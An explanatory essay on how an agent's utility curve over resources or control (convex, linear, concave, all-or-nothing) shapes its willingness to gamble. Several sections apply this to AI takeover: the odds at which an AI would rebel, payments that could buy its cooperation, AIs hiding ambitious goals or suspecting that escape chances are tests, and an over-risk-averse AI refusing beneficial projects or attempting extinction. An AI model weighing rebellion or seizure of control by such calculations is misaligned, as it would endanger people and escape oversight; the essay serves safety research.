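# Value structures that make an agent's utility convex in resources or control

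## What does it mean for utility to be convex in resources or control?

An agent's utility is convex in resources when each further unit is worth more to it than the one before. Such an agent prefers a gamble to a guaranteed amount equal to the gamble's expected value. For example, it would choose a coin flip for the whole world over a guaranteed half. Economists usually assume the opposite, that each extra dollar matters a little less than the last, so people pay to avoid risk. Convex utility appears in their work on gambling and pay contracts. It has also appeared more recently in writing about advanced AI, because an agent willing to risk everything for total control is hard to dissuade by offering it a smaller share.

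Resources here are whatever an agent can use for many ends, such as matter, energy, computation or money. The amount an agent holds is r, where r = 1 means everything available. Control is the share of decisions or territory that the agent can settle without the consent of others. An agent's share of control can differ from its share of resources. For example, a shareholder with 51 percent of the votes owns about half of a company but can decide nearly everything in it.

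Convexity here describes the agent's utility over resources, U(r), which is how good an outcome the agent can expect from holding an amount r. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a March 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar definition. The agent need not care about resources for their own sake. It may want knowledge, children or paperclips, and value matter and money only as a means to get them.

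### Expected utility and Jensen's inequality

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An agent that follows expected utility theory picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Utility numbers come from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a person who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The person is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff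 at 1. The ends of the scale are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Changing the zero point or the unit therefore never turns a convex curve into a concave one.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this procedure works. An agent acts as if it maximised expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. It must be able to compare any two lotteries, its preferences must never be circular, it must be indifferent between any middling outcome and some lottery over a better and a worse one, and mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries must never reverse its preference between them. These conditions don't restrict how U curves, so an agent can satisfy all four even if it would gamble the rest of the world's land to gain the last acre.

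When utility is convex in resources, the marginal value of resources, which is the slope of U, rises as the agent gets more. If U(r) = r², where r is the agent's share of all resources, the first tenth adds 0.01 to its utility and the last tenth adds 0.19. With the concave function U(r) = √r, the first tenth adds 0.32 and the last adds 0.05.

Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, connects this slope to risk. If U is convex and R is an uncertain amount of resources, then

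E[U(R)] ≥ U(E[R]),

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. In words, the average utility of a gamble is at least the utility of getting the average amount for sure. Concave functions reverse the inequality, and for a straight line the two sides are equal. A picture gives the reason. Draw a straight line between two points on a curve that bends upward, and the line lies above the curve. The line carries the values of gambles between the two points, and the curve carries the values of certain amounts. For U(r) = r² the gap between the two sides is exactly the variance of the gamble, so among gambles with the same average this agent always takes the one with the widest spread.

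Economists often describe the same fact using the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values as much as a gamble. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, notes that this amount is below the gamble's average for someone who avoids risk and above it for someone who seeks risk. For example, a coin flip between getting everything (1) and nothing (0) has an average of 0.5. The agent with utility √r would trade the flip for a certain 0.25, while the agent with utility r² would need about 0.71.

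*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which the research organisation Forethought argues for training AI systems to avoid risk in resources, says that differences in utility show only which gambles an agent prefers. They do not determine how hard it will work for the next dollar, so a convex agent with very little may work as hard as one with a great deal. The LessWrong essay does say that a convex agent wants resources more the more it has, but it admits that this claim may mean little until expected values are considered.

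The other caution is that the curvature of U may reflect an agent's attitude to gambling rather than the value it places on extra resources. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, reviews an old complaint against expected utility theory on this point. Two people might both insist that each extra pound is worth the same to them however much they have, yet one accepts an even bet of £100 because he enjoys gambling and the other refuses because he hates it. The theory can represent this difference only through the shape of U, so it assigns the first person a convex utility function and the second a concave one. That may be good enough for predicting bets, but not for identifying which goals have increasing returns, because a taste for gambling is not a feature of the goal.

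### The break-even probability

A single number makes different curves easy to compare. Suppose an agent can keep a certain share s, or take a gamble that gives everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. Set U(0) = 0. The gamble is worth p × U(1) and the certain share is worth U(s), so the agent is indifferent when

p = U(s) / U(1).

This is the break-even probability, and the agent gambles at any better odds. The choice has the same structure as the holiday lottery, with "nothing" in place of Amsterdam and "everything" in place of Cardiff. Machina's sketch of the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof constructs the whole utility scale from such probabilities. If "nothing" has utility 0 and "everything" has utility 1, a share's utility equals its break-even probability.

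| Utility over resources | Certain tenth | Certain half | Certain nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| √r (concave) | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| r (linear) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| r² (convex) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| (2^(10r) − 1) / (2^10 − 1) (convex) | 0.001 | 0.03 | just under 0.50 |
| 1 if r = 1, otherwise 0 (all-or-nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column for a certain half gives the lowest chance of the whole that each agent would accept in exchange. The concave agent needs a 71 percent chance, and the agent with r² needs 25 percent. The linear row matches Forethought's opening example, in which an AI with linear utility and a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe will not stay peaceful for less than half of it. In the bottom row, an agent whose goal succeeds only at r = 1 has no reason to keep a smaller share, so it would give up the half for any chance above zero.

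The fourth row adapts the LessWrong essay's "exponential agent", whose utility doubles with every added unit. The row assumes that everything available amounts to ten units, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. With k doublings between nothing and everything, the break-even probability for a certain half is 1 / (2^(k/2) + 1). One doubling gives 0.41, which makes the agent mildly risk-seeking. Ten give 0.03, and a hundred give less than one in a quadrillion. In the essay's story, the agent's utility doubles with each new bit of memory. The agent already owns almost the whole world except one house, where the last human can destroy everything. Taking the house would multiply the agent's utility by 2 to the power of 300 billion, so it attacks at odds of one in eighty billion. An agent with utility r² would leave the house alone in the same position, so the attack results from the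 huge exponent and not from convexity alone.

An agent with an exponential utility curve is equally risk-seeking at every level of wealth. Economists measure local curvature with the Arrow–Pratt index, −U″(r)/U′(r), which is positive for agents that avoid risk and negative for those that seek it. For r² the index is −1/r, so the agent becomes less keen on bets of a fixed size as it grows richer, but for the exponential curve the index is constant. If the exponential agent's utility doubles with each additional tenth of the world, it will stake a tenth to win another tenth whenever the chance of winning exceeds one in three, whether it holds a fifth of the world or four fifths. Forethought recommends that AI systems have the mirror image of this curve, with an aversion to risk that stays constant as wealth grows.

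### Three ways in: value, conversion and situation

An agent that cares about something other than resources must first turn resources into that thing. Write g(r) for the amount of the valued thing that r units of resources can produce, and v for how much the agent values that amount. Then

U(r) = v(g(r)).

In Forethought's paperclip example, an AI values only paperclips and is indifferent to risk in them, so v is linear. It also believes, correctly, that each unit of resources makes one more unit of paperclips, so g is linear too. If it chooses whatever it thinks best serves its values, it must be indifferent to risk in resources. Forethought conjectures that training such an AI to avoid risk in resources would mainly change its values, since an AI that became irrational or badly mistaken about the uses of resources would do worse in the rest of its training. By the same logic, if an agent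 seeks risk in resources and is neither confused nor irrational, the cause must be a curve in v, a curve in g, or the circumstances in which it acts.

Calculus separates the first two. Differentiating twice gives

U″ = v″(g) × (g′)² + v′(g) × g″.

The term with v″ describes the agent's attitude to having more of the thing it values, and the term with g″ describes the technology for producing it. A collector who wants a complete set of ten coins, and pays the same price for each, has a linear g and a convex v, because the tenth coin matters far more than the first. Someone who values every printed book equally, but must buy a press before printing any, has a linear v and a convex g. Spending produces no books until it covers the price of the press, and a steady number per dollar after that. The idea that one doubled brain is worth more than two ordinary ones also puts the convexity in g. The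 two terms can cancel. If output grows with the square of resources and the agent values output by its square root, U(r) is r, so the agent is indifferent to risk despite increasing returns in production.

The division between v and g depends partly on what we choose to count. If we count the collector's complete sets instead of single coins, the convexity moves from v to g, but U does not change. The division is still useful because changes in technology or prices can change g without changing v. For example, if a cheap secondhand press became available, the printer would be much less willing to gamble, while the collector would be as willing as before.

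The third source is rules and rivals. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), a paper in mathematical finance, gives the example of option-like pay contracts, which create ranges of increasing returns for managers even when their underlying utility is concave. Suppose a manager earns a tenth of whatever a fund gains above $100 million and bears none of the losses. When the fund is at exactly $100 million, a coin flip between $80 million and $120 million leaves it no better off on average but raises the manager's expected bonus from nothing to $1 million. Even a very cautious manager would take the bet, since the bonus can't fall below zero. Forethought observes that employers design pay this way on purpose, because hedge fund traders dislike risk to their own wealth and bonuses bring them closer to indifference about risk to the fund's.

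The paperclip case has a similar structure. Forethought supposes that, as things stand, people would quickly modify or shut down an AI that started making paperclips while still under human control. Small holdings are then useless to the AI because it can't use them to make paperclips, and only a successful takeover yields much. So although its goal is linear in paperclips, its payoff from resources is close to all-or-nothing. Forethought's proposal to pay AI systems and let them spend the money on nearly anything they like would remove that part of the problem without changing the AI's values.

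### Convex in what, and over what range?

An agent's utility can be convex in one measure and linear or concave in another. If an agent wants to run a company and cares equally about every decision it can settle, its utility is linear in control. As a function of the shares it owns, however, its utility is nearly flat up to one half, jumps there, and is nearly flat again afterwards. Similarly, an agent that values every hectare of land equally has utility that is linear in territory. Its utility is concave in money if sellers charge more as land grows scarce, and convex in money if they offer discounts for large purchases. Any increasing utility function is even linear in some measure, since utility is always linear in itself. A description of an agent as convex therefore needs to name the variable, and the variable that matters is the one the agent can stake, trade or divide.

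U is globally convex if its slope rises over the whole range from 0 to 1, and locally convex if its slope rises only over some interval. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used a locally convex curve in 1948 to explain why the same people buy insurance and visit casinos. As Stefánsson presents it, their curve is convex for relatively small sums and concave for larger ones. The LessWrong essay suggests, without offering data, that people's utility may be convex at first, then concave for a long stretch, then linear at the far end, where concern for others dominates.

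Indivisible goods are one well-understood source of a convex stretch. In *A Note on the Joint Occurrence of Insurance and Gambling* (2008), the agents usually avoid risk, but some of the things they want, such as a holiday home or retirement, are useful only whole. Someone a little short of the price may therefore gamble to reach it, while the very poor, who could not reach it, and the very rich, who can already afford it, do not gamble. The convexity comes from g and covers only a middle band of wealth. The note includes two examples in which the effect can break down, one where time is continuous and one where the indivisible good comes in a continuum of qualities, so that a buyer can settle for a slightly worse house. The economist Ng Yew-Kwang had published the basic idea in 1965.

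The concave envelope of a utility function U shows the ranges of resources in which an agent will gamble. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* defines it as the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. The agent gains from a fair bet only where the envelope lies above U, and there it does better by betting between the nearest points on either side where the envelope meets U. For example, if a goal needs 0.6 of all resources and gains nothing from more, the envelope runs straight from 0 to 0.6 and is level after that. An agent with 0.3 takes an even chance of doubling it or losing it all, and stops gambling once it has 0.6. If U is convex everywhere, the envelope runs straight from 0 to 1, and the agent would accept a fair bet between having nothing and having everything from any position in between.

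### A clash of terms, and a test

Convex utility is nearly the opposite of what economists call "convex preferences". In consumer theory, preferences are convex when mixtures are at least as good as extremes, so someone indifferent between ten apples and ten oranges likes five of each at least as well. An agent with the convex utility x² + y² over two goods does not have convex preferences. It gets a utility of 1 from one unit of either good but only 0.5 from half a unit of each, so it prefers either extreme to the mixture. The LessWrong essay recommends the terms "accelerating" and "decelerating" for convex and concave utility, which are clearer, but the older words are too well established to drop. Mathematicians count a straight line as both convex and concave, but here "convex" implies that the slope rises somewhere, and a straight line is called linear.

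To find out whether a particular goal makes utility convex, it helps to put two questions to it.

1. **The coin flip.** Would the agent swap a certain half of everything for an even chance of the whole?
2. **Pooling.** Does one combined holding produce more of what the agent values than two separate halves, both of which serve the same goal?

The coin-flip question is about U, and the answer is yes when the break-even probability of a half is below 0.5, that is, when U(1) > 2U(½). The pooling question is about g, and the answer is yes when g(1) > 2g(½). Because the pooling question involves no chance, a liking or dislike of gambling cannot distort the answer. This addresses part of the complaint that Stefánsson reviews.

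The two answers must agree if the agent values each unit of output equally and is free to use whatever it holds, but they can differ otherwise. An agent whose output grows with the square of its resources, but who values output only by its fourth root, gains from pooling and still refuses the coin flip, because its U(r) is √r. The coin collector who has half the money needed for a set takes the flip, although pooling buys no extra coins.

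The coin flip tests for convexity only over the full range from nothing to everything, so it can miss convexity within a smaller range. A goal that needs 0.4 of all resources fails the test, because a certain half already meets it in full. Yet an agent with that goal and only 0.2 in hand would risk it all for an even chance of 0.4. The test should therefore be repeated over the range actually at stake, comparing a certain middle amount with an even chance of either end. For example, the fund manager prefers an even chance of $80 million or $120 million to a certain $100 million. This appetite for risk comes from the contract rather than from any advantage in pooling money, since one fund of $120 million holds no more than two of $60 million. A bonus that shrank with losses as fast as it grew with gains would remove it.

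## Which goals give constant or diminishing returns instead?

An agent gains nothing by trading a guaranteed half of everything for a 50% chance of the whole if the second half is worth no more to it than the first. This may be because the agent has already achieved its goal (a satiable goal), because it has used up its best projects (a concave goal), or because it can repeat the same project for as long as its resources last (a resource-linear goal). These goals differ greatly in how large a guaranteed share the agent needs before it will stop gambling on total control.

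### Goals that an agent can finish

A satiable goal can be fully met with a limited amount of resources, and anything beyond that adds nothing. If the limit is a share c, utility rises until the agent holds c and then stays flat. An agent that already holds c has a break-even probability of 1, so it refuses every gamble that has any chance of failing.

Hunger comes close to this. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that almost anyone would lie or steal if they could eat no other way, yet hunger does little harm in a society where food is easy to get honestly. The essay's main AI counterpart is a system that wants a grader to give its work a high score. Developers can satisfy that preference very easily. They could even compute a training update from a perfect score and never use the updated model, provided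 the AI doesn't mind. In the essay's example, an AI called Alex will not give up a guaranteed perfect score for anything with more than a 1 percent chance of a zero, so its break-even probability is about 0.99.

Small differences in a goal can determine whether it is satiable. Developers can easily give an AI a high score, but an AI that wants high scores because they will give it lasting influence over later models wants something hard to provide. Redwood Research also lists goals about distant places or the far future as hard to satisfy, since developers have little control over what happens there.

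Even an agent with a satiable goal can have some use for more resources, because it may want to protect what it has. Suppose it has a 98 percent chance of securing its goal with a tenth of all resources, and a 99.9 percent chance with all of them. Its utility still rises slightly after the first tenth. It would break even on risking that tenth to seize everything if the probability of success were 0.98 / 0.999, or about 0.981, so it would try only if success were almost certain.

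### A cap does not make a goal concave

A utility function can be bounded, meaning it has a ceiling, without being concave, meaning its slope falls. Suppose a minister wants every pair of a country's 100 towns to be able to telephone each other, and values each connected pair equally. Connecting 50 towns makes 1,225 pairs, while connecting all 100 makes 4,950. Half the towns therefore provide only about a quarter of the value, so the minister would prefer an even chance of connecting all the towns or none to connecting 50 for certain. The minister's utility is convex up to 100 towns, where it reaches its maximum because every pair is connected.

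Utility can also have diminishing returns without being bounded. The square root of wealth, for example, grows more and more slowly as wealth increases, but it has no upper limit.

Since r cannot exceed 1, any utility function that never decreases in r has a maximum at r = 1. Whether satiation affects an agent's behavior depends on where the curve levels off compared with the amounts at stake. A collector who would be content with a million galaxies is satiable in principle, but will behave like an insatiable one if only a thousand are within reach.

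### Running out of good projects

Doing the best things first is often enough to make utility concave. Suppose a health charity values every life equally and has three projects that cost $1 million each and would save 100, 40 and 10 lives. The charity funds them in that order, so $1 million saves 100 lives, $2 million saves 140 and $3 million saves 150. If it has $1 million for certain, it should risk the money for a chance of $3 million only when that chance exceeds 100/150, or two in three, whereas a fair gamble would offer one in three.

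The charity values the last ten lives as much as the first ten, and it does not dislike risk. In U(r) = v(g(r)), v is therefore a straight line and all the curvature is in g. The slope of g at any budget is the value per dollar of the next project. If an agent funds the projects with the highest value per dollar first, that slope never rises as the budget grows.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill about whether future people will bring about a very good world, describes a list of this kind, with easily cured diseases at the top and extreme poverty next. The ordering is the same, although the essay uses the list to show that people with different moral views may agree about the first items and disagree about later ones.

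Sorting projects by value produces a concave curve only if each project is small compared with the budget and none depends on another. Suppose the charity's best project costs $2 million and saves 150 lives, and its only other project costs $1 million and saves 40. The first million saves 40 lives, the second adds 110 and the third adds 40. The charity's utility is convex between nothing and $2 million, and with $1 million, it would risk all the money on any chance above 27 percent of doubling it. New technology can also make the slope rise again. A rich person who has run out of things worth buying may find many more after a decade of invention. Diminishing returns are therefore a reasonable default for an agent with many small and varied uses for its resources, but less certain for one with a few large uses.

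### Goals that never run out

Now suppose that another $1 million always saves another 100 lives. The charity's best project never runs out, so its utility is linear in money. A goal is linear in resources when the agent can keep making the same valued unit, and each unit takes as many resources and counts for as much as the last. Making paperclips is the standard example. Total utilitarianism, the moral view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, has the same structure if people can keep creating equally happy lives with the same resources per life. If a second identical life counted for less than the first, or if the agent had to fetch matter from ever farther away, returns would diminish.

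*Convergence and Compromise* illustrates the contrast with an example in which most people hold common-sense moral views, which a flourishing Milky Way would almost fully satisfy. A smaller group of total utilitarians could use every other reachable galaxy, and more if they were available.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that selfish goals are usually concave and altruistic goals usually linear, since most people's self-interested wants diminish quickly as they grow richer. But they see nothing incoherent in exceptions. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items, or to see ever more shrines to their own image. The galaxy collector values each addition by itself, unlike the coin collector who needs a complete set, so their utility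 is linear rather than convex.

The essay also uses billionaires' giving as a rough check on how quickly selfish wants are satisfied. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that yield. If their own wants were nearly satisfied and they cared even a little about others, one might expect them to give more. This is weak evidence, as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge. Billionaires may keep their money to control companies or to give it away later, and neither motive shows how much they enjoy the last dollar they spend on themselves. Still, the figures suggest that we can't reliably infer from an agent's wealth whether its selfish wants are satisfied. Many agents have both satiable and linear goals, and which of these governs large gambles is a separate problem.

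### Bostrom's contrast between people and AI

Nick Bostrom used these distinctions, though not under these names, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked why a group of people with an overwhelming technological lead might decline to take over the world, and whether the same reasons would restrain an AI. One reason he gave is that people's preferences over resources seldom fit an "unbounded aggregative utility function", meaning roughly one that adds up the value of every unit and has no ceiling. A person will not usually bet everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. Bostrom argued that this is because most resources have diminishing returns for individuals and governments, which need not be true of AIs.

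Both bets are fair, so an agent with linear utility would be indifferent to them and would accept either if the odds improved slightly. Refusing them is a sign of concave utility, but not of a ceiling. The square-root agent has no ceiling, yet it values the first bet at only 0.71 of what it already has and the second at 0.32. Bostrom's conclusion that an AI might be more willing than people to take a risky route to world control does not depend on convexity, because an AI with linear utility would take risks that almost no government would. The passage shows that such an AI is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

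Bostrom also mentions restraints that don't depend on the shape of U. People may refuse to do certain things whatever the payoff, or they may "satisfice", meaning they settle for any option that is good enough. A satisficer resembles an agent with a satiable goal, which gets nothing from having more, but the satisficer may agree that more would be better and still not pursue it.

Four years earlier, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), the researcher Carl Shulman had considered AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. He argued that a lower chance of victory makes such an AI less dangerous, because it is less likely to win and has less reason to fight when it could cooperate. Its choice depends on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with the utilities of victory and defeat. Suppose that people offer an AI a tenth of everything,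 and that it gets nothing if it fights and loses. If its utility is linear, it prefers the offer whenever its chance of victory is below 10 percent. If a tenth gives it 95 percent of the utility it would get from having everything, it prefers the offer at any chance below 95 percent. Shulman suggested that developers who cannot make robustly safe AIs might build ones that can be satisfied with few resources, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what cooperation and victory would give the AI.

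Shulman went further in the abstract of a later talk, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (2011). He argued that, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, very different utility functions lead to risk aversion in resources, so most AIs would accept a credible offer unless they were very likely to win a conflict. Designers could then strengthen this tendency. He did not specify the exceptions or the mechanism in the abstract. Running out of good projects would explain risk aversion in AIs with many varied aims, but not in one that wants more and more of a single thing it can copy. How narrow the exceptions are therefore depends on which goals AIs actually acquire, which we can't learn by counting possible utility functions. Fifteen years later, in *Risk-Averse AIs*, Forethought is less optimistic and does not rely on risk aversion emerging from most goals.

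### What it costs to buy cooperation

The paper includes a worked example that puts a price on the difference. It gives an AI the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects later. This is the curve that Forethought recommends, and economists call its steady aversion to risk constant absolute risk aversion. The function is also bounded above. Utility is 0 at $0, 0.63 at $100 and 0.99 at $461, and it never reaches 1.

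The AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. Success would bring an arbitrarily large fortune, and failure would leave it with nothing. People promise to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, but it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that they will keep the promise. Rebellion is then worth almost exactly 0.50 and cooperation is worth 0.51 × u(x), so the AI cooperates if u(x) is above 0.50/0.51, or about 0.980. Since u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x), x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393 (Forethought gives about $394). If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that is worth the same as a wage of around 10 cents a day.

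More generally, write p for the AI's chance of a successful rebellion, q for its confidence in payment, and α for the coefficient in the exponent, here 0.01. The smallest sufficient offer is

x = (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)).

The offer needed falls quickly as the AI becomes more confident that it will be paid. No sum is enough if the AI thinks payment is 50 percent likely or less. The offer is $622 at 50.1 percent, $179 at 60 percent, and $69 if the AI is certain of payment.

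An AI with linear or convex utility requires a much larger offer. If it is certain to receive what it is offered, the offer must exceed the certainty equivalent of its gamble on takeover. At a 50 percent chance of success, that is half of all resources for linear utility and about 71 percent for r². The table compares these agents with one whose utility is √r, at the same chance of success.

| Utility | Smallest offer if payment is certain | Smallest offer if payment is 51% likely |
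|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | $69 | $393 |
| √r | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
| r | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
| r² | 71% of everything | 99% of everything |

The square-root agent's utility is concave, and with guaranteed payment it costs half as much as the linear agent. When payment is doubtful, this advantage almost disappears, because the offer must give the agent 98 percent of the value of having everything, and √r reaches that level only near the top of the range. Forethought's agent is cheap because its utility has almost levelled off within the first few hundred dollars. For deals with an agent that doubts it will be paid, it matters more that utility levels off early than that it is concave, which is one reason the paper recommends constant absolute risk aversion over other kinds.

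A deal can be affordable even if the AI is less risk-averse. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer is 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million, or a wage of about $1,000 a day. Such an AI looks almost indifferent to risk in ordinary bets. It values an even chance of $2,001 or nothing at about $1,000, yet it still prefers a 51 percent chance of $3.94 million to a 50 percent chance of the universe. Risk aversion can also be too strong. An AI with a very large α would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it than accept a 51 percent chance of earning $394 honestly.

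### Where the deal fails

The formula has no solution when p is at least as large as q, so these payments cannot restrain an AI that thinks it is at least as likely to win as to be paid. Forethought accepts that this probably applies to extremely powerful AIs. It hopes to make deals with weaker ones first, including the same systems earlier in training, when they may suspect that an apparent chance to escape is a test. Those AIs could admit to any hidden goals or help with safety research before stronger systems arrive. Redwood Research says satiation has a similar limit, and adds that an AI with a hidden ambitious goal may pursue it more single-mindedly after developers have satisfied its goals that take few resources to satisfy.

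A more basic difficulty is giving an AI this utility curve in the first place. Companies can train an AI on bets of up to $1,000 and test it on bets of up to $100,000, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in its first experiments with language models, risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly from small stakes to astronomically large ones. None of the choices in those experiments was a real opportunity to seize power, so we don't know whether risk aversion would hold in that case, which matters most.

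The utility function also has a ceiling but no floor, which makes the AI extremely averse to losses. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips, hates red ones, and can always make a blue one or prevent a red one for one dollar. With α = 0.01, the AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. If it cared about human welfare instead of paperclips, such an AI might refuse a hugely beneficial project because of a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises companies to pair this kind of risk aversion with following instructions within set limits, not with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

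## When does an all-or-nothing goal make the last unit of control worth the most?

An all-or-nothing goal has no value to an agent until the agent holds a threshold amount, T, of resources or control, and has its full value from then on. The last unit of control is worth the most only if T is all or nearly all of the total. If T is lower, the most valuable unit comes earlier, and an agent that already holds it has good reason to be careful.

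### Where the threshold lies

Suppose a diplomat wants a treaty that takes effect only if all 27 member states of the European Union ratify it. If r is the share of states that ratify, the diplomat's utility is 0 when r < 1 and 1 when r = 1, so all the utility comes from the 27th ratification. This step function is convex over the whole range, because a guaranteed average of two different shares is always below 1 and has utility 0, while a gamble between the two shares has an expected utility of at least 0.

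The diplomat ranks gambles by the chance of ending with all 27 states on her side. She does not care whether a failed attempt leaves her with 26 or none, so a threat to take away states she has already won over would deter her only if it made unanimity less likely. The law requires unanimity in her case, but in other cases an agent needs total control because a rival with any remaining power could undo the result.

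Suppose a governing party wants to amend a constitution, which takes two thirds of the seats in parliament. If the party can have 60 percent of the seats for certain or an even chance of 50 or 70 percent, it should gamble, because 60 percent is useless for this purpose. If it can have 70 percent for certain or an even chance of 60 or 80 percent, it should take the 70. Each gamble has the same expected share of seats as the certain option, so a party that accepts the first and refuses the second has a utility that is neither convex nor concave overall.

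### When the agent does not know the threshold

The party may not know how many seats it needs, since some of its own members may vote against the amendment. Its utility from a share r is then the probability that r is enough:

U(r) = P(T ≤ r).

The slope of this curve at any point is the probability density of T there, or how likely the threshold is to lie near that value. Utility is therefore convex where the density rises and concave where it falls. If T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then U(r) = r, and the agent is indifferent to fair gambles even though its goal is all-or-nothing.

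| What the agent believes about T | Break-even probability for a certain half | Value of the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| T is exactly 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly spread between 0.8 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Density rises steadily from zero, so U(r) = r² | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Evenly spread between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Density falls steadily to zero, so U(r) = 2r − r² | 0.75 | 0.01 |

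Suppose an agent can either keep a guaranteed half of all resources or gamble on getting everything or nothing. Its break-even probability is the same whether it knows the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6 or has no idea where the threshold is. But the agent that knows the range gains nothing from the last tenth of resources, and it would gamble eagerly if it held only 0.3. If the probability density over possible thresholds is bell-shaped with its peak at 0.6, utility is convex up to 0.6 and concave above it.

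Failure can make an agent more willing to gamble. Suppose it starts with no idea what T is, acquires 0.8 of everything, and finds that this isn't enough to achieve the goal. It now knows that T is between 0.8 and 1, so it has moved from the fourth row of the table to the second. Its 0.8 used to be worth 0.8 but is now worth nothing unless the agent can add to it, so the agent would stake all of it on any chance of getting more.

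### Goals with several indispensable parts

Convexity also arises when a goal requires several things to go right. Suppose a navy can enforce a blockade only by holding three straits, and a share r of the available ships gives it a probability r of holding each one. If the three outcomes are independent, the blockade succeeds with probability r³. Half the ships give a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125, so the navy would trade a guaranteed half of the ships for any chance above one in eight of having them all. The last tenth of the ships adds 0.271 to the probability of success, compared with 0.001 for the first tenth.

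If a goal has k indispensable parts, an agent with a share r of control has an r^k chance of success, which approaches the step function as k grows. With a hundred parts, a share of 0.9 gives about a 0.003 percent chance, and even 0.99 gives only 37 percent.

A goal that requires all k of its parts is another case of an uncertain threshold. Suppose each part has its own independent threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent succeeds if its resources or control, r, exceed the highest threshold, which has probability r^k. Each part alone would make utility linear, so the convexity comes entirely from needing all of them. *Risky Curves* (Friedman and Sunder, 2011) gives a tournament with a single prize as an example of the same mathematics. A contestant's expected prize is proportional to the chance of beating one rival, raised to the power of the number of rivals. With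 two rivals whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a score of x wins with probability x².

If any one of the parts is enough, utility is concave instead of convex. An admiral who needs only one of three straits succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)³, so half the ships give an 87.5 percent chance of success.

The r^k formula assumes that the chance of holding each part is independent of the others and grows in proportion to r. Both assumptions often fail. If a single storm would scatter the ships in all three straits or in none, the blockade succeeds with probability r and utility is linear. If half the ships are enough to hold each strait with 95 percent probability, they enforce the whole blockade with 86 percent probability. When the chance of holding one part is r^a, the chance of holding all k is r^(ak), which is convex only if ak is greater than 1. With three straits and steeply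 diminishing returns at each (a = 1/3), utility is linear. A long list of requirements therefore doesn't show that an agent's utility is convex.

### Insurance, lottery tickets and a step up in class

Economists came to study thresholds by trying to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, a puzzle that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took up in 1948. Starmer (2004) recounts in *Friedman's Risky Methodology* that earlier economists were so sure of diminishing marginal utility that they struggled to fit gambling into any theory of utility. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the late nineteenth century, concluded that people do not maximise utility when they face risk. Friedman and Savage assumed that people do maximise utility, but dropped the assumption that marginal utility always falls.

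Their curve is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. In a passage that Chang (2008) quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow said that insurance makes sense if marginal utility mostly falls between the two possible incomes, and gambling makes sense if it mostly rises. A house fire would leave a family far below its present wealth, and a lottery win would put it far above, so one curve can explain both purchases only if it is concave first and convex at higher wealth.

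Friedman and Savage suggested that social class could produce this shape. *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2012) summarises the idea: extra wealth has diminishing value while a person stays within the lower or upper class, but increasing value when it lifts them from one to the other. The class boundary is a threshold, with utility concave on both sides. *Risk Attitudes over Wealth under Discrete Status Levels* (Buschena and Zilberman, 1992) formalised the idea, with separate levels of status that people reach by chance.

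Friedman and Sunder retell it without assuming a taste for status. A working-class family near the boundary spends part of every extra dollar on private schooling. Once it can afford to move to a neighbourhood with better public schools, it no longer needs private schooling and keeps more of each further dollar. The family could be risk-neutral over what it has left after such expenses and still appear to seek risk in income. The convexity is then in the conversion function, g, rather than in the family's values. This explanation also fits the evidence better, since Friedman and Sunder report that sixty years of research had not found stable convex stretches in people's utility.

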